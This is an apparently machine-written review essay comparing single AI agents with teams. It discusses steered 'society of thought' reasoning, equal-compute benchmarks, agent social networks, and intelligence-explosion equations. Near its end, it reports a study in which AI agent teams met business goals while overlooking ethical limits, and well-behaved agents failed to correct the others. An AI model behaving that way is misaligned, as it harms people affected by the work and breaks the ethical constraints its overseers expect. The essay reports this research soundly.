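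Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but when a reasoning model is wrong, asking it again is less likely to produce a different answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found an extreme case in the American law school admission test. When leading models made mistakes, they usually chose the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a majority vote could not correct those mistakes.

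One could tell the copies to think differently. Nitarach (2026) tried this in *Model Capability Dominates*, using 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A model that attempted each problem eight times and took the majority answer solved 39.3 problems on average. Nitarach then told some of the copies to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Three mixtures of these strategies scored 40, 40 and 38, within the normal variation between runs. Although the copies started differently, they still had the same knowledge and abilities.

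Voting is only one way to use a community. In Nitarach's competition, the same model found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45 of the 50 problems, but a vote can reject a right answer that only a few attempts find. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

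If the machine can check answers reliably, only one of its simulated minds needs to find the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the correct proof among a thousand attempts, even if the other 999 all contain the same mistake. Independent judgement matters most where no such check exists, as in choosing a research plan or interpreting an ambiguous law.

The machine could also try to make its members less alike. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point doesn't seem to be enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that adding a retrained copy to a panel raised the effective number by only 0.11. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. A sealed machine might therefore keep older versions of itself as critics, or train its members on different parts of its records. How well this would work for a superintelligence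 is unknown.

Even very different simulated minds could share a mistake that came from the machine's records. If the records gave the wrong dose for a drug, a thousand simulated doctors could discover the mistake only if something else in the records conflicted with it.

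## Simulated dialogue inside a single reasoning model

Before answering, today's reasoning models may write text that resembles a conversation, with a question, an answer, an objection to that answer and a new attempt. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these passages simulate a debate among distinct viewpoints, and that the debate helps the models reason well. The study is co-authors James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas's main experimental support for the view that reasoning is social even inside one mind.

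### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects to six models. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length first. The most useful comparisons are between DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, and between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B, because the two models in each pair started from the same model.

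Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as the judge. It read each reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer, and counted four behaviours:

- **Question and answer:** the trace poses a question and later answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
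- **Reconciliation:** it combines conflicting views.

The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once. The comparisons adjust for the problem and the length of the trace.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
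| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 did not show the increase in conflict that a theory about debate would predict. It did take on "negative" social roles more often than DeepSeek-V3, by 16 points, but these roles include expressing uncertainty as well as disagreeing.

DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more of this dialogue on harder problems. It averaged about seven perspective shifts per trace on graduate-level science questions and about 1.5 on simple true-or-false logic problems.

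The judge then had to count the perspectives in each trace and, for each one, fill in a personality questionnaire, describe its expertise and mark the passages that belonged to it. In one chemistry problem it found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace, including a sceptical "critical verifier". The online essay *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the non-reasoning models 1.4.

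To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and merged each debate into a single block of text. The judge's count of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, and 69% in debates with four. Its estimates of the diversity of the speakers' expertise had a correlation of 0.55 with estimates based on their biographies.

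This is good evidence that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but every debate had at least two, so the judge never had to recognise a text with only one. A judge that counted one speaker too many in every debate would still get a perfect rank correlation, because the debates would stay in the same order. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that Kim and colleagues don't seem to have validated the personality scores as rigorously, so those scores are weaker still.

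The judge's instructions make this problem worse. They list words such as "wait", "but" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with corrections and moves from calculating to checking. A mathematician who adds a column of figures and then checks the total could count as two perspectives. In one published example, a model tries four sums in a row and notes after each that the result misses the target. The judge assigned the whole list to a single perspective, yet counted four conflicts of perspectives in it.

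### Strengthening one feature

Kim and colleagues also changed a model while it was reasoning, because counting can't show whether the dialogue helps. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large catalogue. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as French or computer code. Researchers can strengthen a feature by steering, which means adding its pattern to the activations as the model writes.

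The researchers used a catalogue of 32,768 features for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. From the features that respond mostly to conversation, they picked feature 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" that express surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

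The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 such puzzles without steering and 54.8% with the feature strengthened. Weakening the feature by the same amount lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours, even after adjusting for length.

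To check whether strengthening any feature would have helped, Kim and colleagues steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with the conversational features. This difference is real but far smaller than the gain of nearly 28 points from feature 30939, so most of that gain comes from something that conversational features don't generally share. The conversational features also had to respond near the beginnings of sentences, a requirement Kim and colleagues don't mention for the others.

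They also estimated how much of the gain came from four habits that earlier research had linked to good reasoning: checking results, going back after a failure, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. In their statistical model, steering had an effect of 0.066 through these habits and 0.228 by other routes, so the habits account for 0.066/0.294, or about 22%, of the total. The other 78% doesn't necessarily come from conversation, because it includes every effect that the counts of these four habits don't capture.

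One thing they may miss is persistence. In the example that Kim and colleagues print, the unsteered model writes seven sentences and gives up on the rules, using numbers such as 2.5 that weren't in the puzzle. The steered model tries one combination after another for several pages until it finds one that works. Countdown rewards this, because anyone can check an answer by doing the sum. If each attempt had an independent 27.1% chance of success, k attempts would succeed with probability

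1 − (1 − 0.271)^k

which is 47% for two attempts and 61% for three. So two or three attempts instead of one would be enough to explain the whole rise to 54.8%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hard puzzle may defeat all of them, so the true number would be higher. But a model that just kept trying could produce the same result without any exchange of viewpoints.

### Training on dialogue and on monologue

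Kim and colleagues next asked whether dialogue would appear in a model that nobody had taught to produce it. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction tuning, and trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the right answer and one tenth on the correct format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common even though they earned no reward. Reconciliation hardly increased.

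By step 120 the model was also writing "we", which Kim and colleagues interpret as two personas recognising that they are a group. This is weak evidence of a group, because mathematicians often write "we" when working alone, and the model's training data presumably included a lot of mathematics.

The best experiment in the study compares dialogue with monologue. Before the reinforcement learning, one copy of the model learned from dialogues in which two to four personas solved puzzles together, and another learned from monologues about the same puzzles. A larger model had written the dialogues and monologues, all of which reached the right answers. Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

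| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

According to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, Qwen-2.5-3B without either kind of preparation had reached only 6% by step 40. Preparing it with monologues therefore added about 22 points at that stage, and using dialogues instead added another 10.

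It is less clear whether the advantage lasts. According to the study's main text, the dialogue-trained models ended up more accurate, but according to the chart's caption, the dialogue-trained and monologue-trained models eventually converge. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* reads the chart as showing near-convergence for Qwen but not for Llama. The abstract in the ICML listing of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* claims faster improvement only over models with no preparation, and omits the comparison with monologue-trained models.

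The dialogues also differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue, one persona reaches 20, another points out that they need 32, and they recalculate. The sample monologue goes almost straight to the answer and checks it once. The dialogues therefore give a model examples of noticing a failure and recovering, which the monologues rarely seem to do. A fairer comparison would use monologues in which the speaker makes the same mistakes and corrects them.

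Dialogue training on Countdown also helped the models learn more quickly to recognise false political claims. But in this test Kim and colleagues compared it only with no preparation, so training on monologues might have helped as much.

### Rival readings

Strengthening the feature clearly raised accuracy, and training on dialogues clearly sped up learning, at least for these small models. Several explanations fit, and more than one could be true:

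| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Distinct viewpoints improve the reasoning | A single viewpoint that makes the same attempts and corrections will do worse |
| Self-correction improves it, in whatever style | A plain monologue with the same corrections will do just as well |
| Persistence improves it | The gain will disappear if both versions make the same number of attempts |
| Surprise makes the model reconsider | Any cue to reconsider will help, with or without personas |
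| The judge finds voices because it is told to look for them | It will also find several voices in one person's working notes |

No experiment in the study distinguishes the first explanation from the next three. Later studies of similar behaviour mostly favour self-correction, but they did not repeat Kim and colleagues' experiments.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that reasoning models correct themselves, consider alternatives and express doubt much more often than ordinary models do. They then had one small model answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times, and compared answers to the same question. With reasoning training, traces that contained a self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than traces that didn't. The difference was only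 5 points for considering alternatives, and there was no clear difference for expressing doubt. If debate were what helped, one would expect considering alternatives to matter more. Their judge had access to the right answers when it labelled the traces, which may have influenced the labels.

The explanation from surprise also has some support. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million traces and reported that small models changed strategy partway through only about 6% of the time, and that doing so seldom improved accuracy. But when a model had been unsure of its answer, asking it again with a sentence such as "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 8.4 points. That sentence contains no persona or opposing view. Asking again also gave the model a second attempt, however, so the gain could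 have come from surprise or persistence.

Wordiness alone is a less likely explanation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares wordy and concise traces that follow the same reasoning, and concludes that content matters rather than length. That finding doesn't count against persistence as an explanation, because a new attempt adds content. Researchers could test dialogue the same way, by rewriting a dialogue as a monologue with every step and correction intact and checking whether the model still benefits.

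As further evidence for distinct viewpoints, Kim and colleagues report that strengthening feature 30939 activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length. But another language model had sorted the features using short descriptions of the text they respond to. It put nearly half of all the features under expertise, and its personality features included one for "references to emotional or sensational themes in narratives". A wider range of such features may show only that the model was using more varied language.

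Experiments on other features give a reason to suspect this. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that seemed to respond to reasoning. Depending on the model and the data, between 45% and 90% of these also responded when a few typical words were inserted into text without reasoning. None of the rest passed all the researchers' tests. Kim and colleagues chose their feature differently, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that researchers can easily mistake a feature that responds to certain words for one that responds to a way of thinking.

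Researchers can also describe and control much the same behaviour without attributing it to different viewpoints or voices. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered three models, including the one that Kim and colleagues later used. They found separate directions in the activations for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty, and used them to make each behaviour more or less common.

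*a closer look at the societies of thought paper* is more favourable to the study than these comparisons suggest. It finds strong evidence that dialogue contributes directly to reasoning and learning, most convincingly in the training experiments. But it adds that the results fit at least three accounts of what happens inside the model. The model may represent several reasoners that exchange ideas, may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful, or may combine competing hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

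In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark goes much further, concluding that models must represent other perspectives or minds to solve hard problems. The study's own results count against "must", because its four instruction-tuned models, whose traces contain little dialogue, correctly answered about 42% of one set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

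The size of the models limits all of these conclusions. Kim and colleagues experimented on models with 3 or 8 billion parameters and only observed the large ones. The later studies used mostly small models, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. A more capable model might simulate viewpoints that really do reveal different things, or it might need less visible dialogue because it makes fewer mistakes. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, perspective shifts became less common after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

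### A structure without outside minds

The study gives moderately good evidence for a weak form of the claim that good thinking depends on a many-minds structure. A model that questions its own work and tries again does better on some problems than one that goes straight to an answer. If a critic's view counts as a second viewpoint, the model benefits from having two. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that the viewpoints must differ in personality or expertise. To test that, researchers would have to keep the attempts and corrections the same and vary only the viewpoints.

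Neither claim implies dependence on outside minds. During the Countdown tests, the model received only a puzzle, and no second mind checked its work before it answered. If Kim and colleagues are right that internal debate caused the improvement, an isolated machine could hold the same debate. Their findings would then support those who argue that a lone superintelligence can supply its own critics.

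The models did depend on other minds during training, because they learned from human writing, which is full of conversations. This may be why their self-correction sounds like dialogue. One could test this by training a model on text without conversations, then rewarding it for right answers and checking whether its reasoning still came to resemble dialogue. Even if it didn't, this would show only that the model had to learn the habit from others, as Vygotsky thought children do, not that it still needed other minds after learning it.

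Countdown is also a poor test of whether a model depends on outside minds, because the puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it and simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right. A real colleague would be more useful where the model lacked a fact or kept making a mistake that all its simulated voices shared. To measure the advantage over an imagined critic, researchers would have to replace that critic with a separate one and keep total computation the same.

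## Comparing one AI agent with many on equal resources

When researchers replace an imagined critic with a separate one, they usually also increase the total computation. A single-agent system is one model working in one context, the text it can draw on while it writes. A multi-agent system is several model instances that pass messages to one another. Five agents that debate for three rounds call the model 15 times, compared with once for a single agent, and they must also read one another's messages. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

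*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with figures from Choi and colleagues. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, but a simple majority vote among the answers they wrote before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement over a single answer therefore came from asking five times, and the debate undid part of it.

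In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the team lost its lead when compared with several independent answers combined without discussion. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines of this kind or baselines that matched them on some resource. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so we can't infer from this average how often teams help in general.

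### One reader with all the evidence

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let Y be the right answer to a question and C a context that contains everything relevant to it. A single agent answers from C. In a team, agents turn C into messages, M, and the last agent answers from those. The argument then runs as follows:

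1. The messages depend only on C, and perhaps on chance.
2. By the data processing inequality, they can't reveal more about the answer than C does: I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).
3. Whatever rule the last agent uses to answer from M, an agent with C could write the same messages itself and then apply the same rule. It would be right just as often.
4. So the best possible agent with C makes no more errors than the best possible agent with M.

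Suppose a detective reads ten witness statements and summarises them for a colleague. The colleague can't recover any vital detail the summary leaves out, and even with a complete summary, the colleague can't reach a conclusion that an ideal detective couldn't have reached alone. In step 3, the single agent matches the team by simulating it, so the argument supports those who think one mind can provide within itself what a society of minds would.

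The argument assumes that the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. When information is divided, as when two people each know the result of a different secret coin toss, a message can carry something new, and a team can do better than any member could alone. An agent that has all the information but uses it imperfectly may overlook a fact in a long context that a colleague with a short summary would have used.

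The argument also leaves out the computation an agent needs to do the work of the team it simulates. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the inequality therefore doesn't settle whether debate or independent voting is better for the same number of tokens, which only experiments can do.

### Results on equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer. They tested two versions of Gemini 2.5, Qwen3, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, contain multi-hop questions, which require several facts in turn. An example would be "Which river runs through the birthplace of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?"

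They arranged the teams in five ways:

- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and agents work through them in order.
- **Subtasks:** agents solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

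The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
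| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens the models hardly reason, and most of the teams do better than the single agent. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrinks from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, is an exception on MuSiQue, where debate beats the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up, although Tran and Kiela treat scores this close as statistically indistinguishable.

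The systems didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question as a single agent, and about 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team used roughly twice as many thinking tokens but answered only 337 of the 1,175 questions correctly, compared with 389 for the single agent.

The team's extra thinking sometimes helped. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, it considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, and the right answer appeared in its reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the single agent. But on the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of them, it wrote down the right answer and then gave a different one.

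*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with three roles. The team had no advantage when it made the same number of model calls as a single agent. Even with two to three times the computation, it only tied the single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

These results favour the view that intelligence belongs to one mind, at least for questions that one agent can consider in full. They are not evidence against the view that intelligence depends on a structure of many minds, because a single agent can still reproduce that structure by questioning its own work.

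### When a fresh context helps

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when a single agent can't use its context well. They damaged the context given to Qwen3 in several ways, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team. At 50% the gap was smaller, and at 70% the team did clearly better. Deleting tokens didn't have this effect, and the single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Working in stages therefore seems to help most when much of the context is corrupted.

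Long tasks can cause a similar problem without any deliberate damage, because a single agent has to carry more and more text from one step to the next. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against what a team loses when one agent summarises its work for another. In a simplified version of their model, a task has L steps, each earlier step adds a small risk a to every later one, and each handover carries a risk h of losing something important. If the risks are small enough to add together, the single agent's extra risk is

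a × (1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = a × L(L − 1)/2

A team with a new agent for every step makes L − 1 handovers, so its extra risk is h(L − 1). The team does better when

L > 2h/a

If a is 0.2% and h is 2%, the team does better than the single agent on tasks of more than 20 steps. If long contexts do no harm, a is zero and the team never does as well as the single agent.

To test the full model, Anchan and Sen had a 20-billion-parameter language model keep a running balance through a list of transactions. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handover lost. From these figures they predicted that a team whose members handled five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at about 10 transactions. The team did win at 20, 50 and 100, but Anchan and Sen didn't test lists short enough for the single agent to win.

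All the agents in this team were copies of one model, so the benefit came from starting with a short context. A single agent could do much the same by writing itself a summary and clearing the rest from its context. Anchan and Sen mention a system that already works this way and call it decomposition without a second agent.

They also cite a larger gain with GPT-5. An expert divided a task about investors' transactions, which were buried in long tables of prices, among specialised agents. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, at about 16% more cost than repeated sampling. Systems that automatically divided the work gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's design raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. GPT-5 could evidently do each part, but the plan came from a human. This is some evidence for dependence on outside minds, though a more capable model might find the plan itself.

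### When no agent has all the evidence

A team should have its clearest advantage when each member knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, choose among four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them.

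One copy that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the evidence was divided among copies that then debated, they chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Debate helped a little, since a vote without discussion was right only 7.7% of the time. But in 94% of cases, at least one copy left out some of its private criteria.

As a control, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the copies' messages with messages about other problems, and accuracy rose to 24.8%. In the real debates, copies that had chosen the wrong candidate saw that others had chosen the same one and rarely changed their answers. The irrelevant messages didn't encourage this agreement.

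The group had the information, and the model could use it once it was all in one place. The agents failed to communicate it well, so having minds with different knowledge isn't enough to make a group intelligent. A larger model might share its evidence much better.

### Which tasks reward a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied societies of thought) compared single agents and teams on a wider range of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams matched budgets. A centralised team had one agent in charge, a decentralised team debated as equals, and a hybrid team did some of both. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and the system combined their answers without voting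 or checking.

The table shows how the teams' scores changed relative to the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
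| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the differences between tasks are more informative. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's official filings while others follow the news or study its operations, and an agent in charge can then combine what they find. In Minecraft, making an object often takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which any agent could do instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

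Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the office tasks, however, decentralised teams outperformed single agents, which already scored 62.9%. The term for the threshold in the statistical model is also no longer significant when the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same task. Because the study covers only six tasks, the threshold is better treated as a rough pattern.

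Centralised teams were far better than single agents at financial analysis and far worse at Minecraft, so neither is better at everything. This favours describing ability with separate scores for different tasks rather than a single number. But models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to do better in every arrangement, as one would expect if a single number captured much of what matters.

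### A society of two million agents

These teams had only a few members, and researchers designed how the members would work together. Li and colleagues tested whether a much larger group would become intelligent without that design. They studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers.

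In the first test, 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam were posted to a society of AI agents, and 98.4% received no comments. The agents' discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of the agents use, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they answered alone. The society therefore did not meet the strict definition, which requires a group to beat its best member.

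Most of that difference comes from agents ignoring the questions. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions produced three correct answers (8.6%), while the two models working alone produced five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%). These counts are too small to show that discussion made the agents worse.

Li and colleagues also tried much easier problems. They posted 103 primary-school arithmetic questions with the necessary facts spread over several comments. Ninety-three received no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies gave the right next number.

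This is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce collective intelligence. But it is only weak evidence against the relational view, because Evans and colleagues attribute human intelligence to institutions and the division of labour, and MoltBook's two million agents barely interacted or read one another's posts.

### Agents that work for different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied groups of recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person, but they all had to share something, such as a budget or a calendar, so they had good reason to interact. For comparison, a single coordinator served everybody. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, and teams did worse than the coordinator in all four.

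In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team that could exchange messages reached 30%, and one without messaging reached 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Messages helped there, but they lowered the success rate in a fully booked clinic where agents had to find places for urgent patients. With Opus 5, teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. Both kinds of team could read the shared calendar and patient notes. The teams with messages usually didn't fail for lack of information. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls and a team with messages missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts in 80% of cases,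 but no agent made the booking.

This study didn't match the amount of computation, but the difference favoured the teams. In one run of 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5, the talking teams used about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used by all the arrangements together. The coordinator had a different advantage, because it saw everyone's requests in one context and had no single person's interests to put first. This made it similar to the single reader in Tran and Kiela's argument.

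Better organisation removed much of the gap. In the clinic, the Opus 5 teams' success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they were told to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3%, apparently without these instructions. The same agents could thus do worse or better than one coordinator depending on their instructions, as someone who locates intelligence in institutions would expect.

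*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an even clearer example of a result that depends on the relation among agents. Nine agents had to choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine chose the larger service, they would complete six jobs and waste the other's capacity. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each received a different one. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both kinds of group, but groups with different numbers used much more of the capacity, so we couldn't predict the difference from how often an individual agent chose each service. A single coordinator who knew the capacities could send six jobs to one service and two to the other.

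### Large teams and mixed teams

Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. Without a single agent given the same computation for comparison, we can't tell how much the teamwork contributed.

*EULER* (2026) compares single models with teams of models in mathematics at nearly equal computing costs. On average, the three single-model conditions produced verified solutions to 8.9, 9.8 and 10.2 problems. A team of identical models solved 11.1, and a team of different models solved 12.8. The mixed team also returned the fewest wrong results. This is the best evidence here for the relational picture, because adding different models helped more than adding copies at about the same cost.

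But mixing models doesn't always help. In a small set of further tests on web searches, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Where mixing does help, an isolated machine could get the same benefit by storing several different models before it lost contact.

A team can differ from its members in ethical behaviour as well as ability. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical rules that the individual models had learned in training. Agents working on one narrow part of a problem tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved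 agents failed to correct the others.

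## What each model implies for an intelligence explosion

AI companies are starting to hand their own research to groups of AI agents, and these groups may soon be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of people. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on how much faster research would go with a thousand times as many researchers.

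### Where minds enter the research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the usual equation for this in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how forecasters have adapted it to AI. With φ for the last exponent, it is

growth of knowledge = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the existing level of knowledge. In forecasts about AI, it usually measures how efficiently software uses computing power.
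- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is, so individual ability enters here.
- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes how well they work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is lower, they make less than that because they duplicate one another's work or struggle to coordinate.
- φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further progress. Earlier discoveries speed up later ones if φ is positive and slow them down if it is negative.

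Ideas may get harder to find as research proceeds. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty new drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

The table shows what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do, with everything else unchanged.

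| λ | Pace of research multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000^0.4, or about 16 |
| 0.75 | 1,000^0.75, or about 178 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, so 0.4 is fairly pessimistic. At 0.4, making each researcher about 16 times as productive would help as much as having 1,000 times as many researchers. A single mind that thought 1,000 times faster, which Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, wouldn't duplicate other researchers' work, so it could do 1,000 times as much as one ordinary researcher, provided its experiments kept up. When λ is low, a company would do better to put its computing power into a few faster or abler minds, if it could, than into many ordinary ones.

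But λ depends on how the researchers organise themselves. If better organisation raised it from 0.4 to 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply the pace by about 32 instead of 16, and a millionfold increase would multiply it by about 1,000 instead of 250. The institutions that Evans and colleagues want to build would therefore matter more as the number of agents grew.

### When research speeds itself up

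Progress can accelerate if AI does the research, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If L rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

growth of knowledge = constant × A^(λ + φ)

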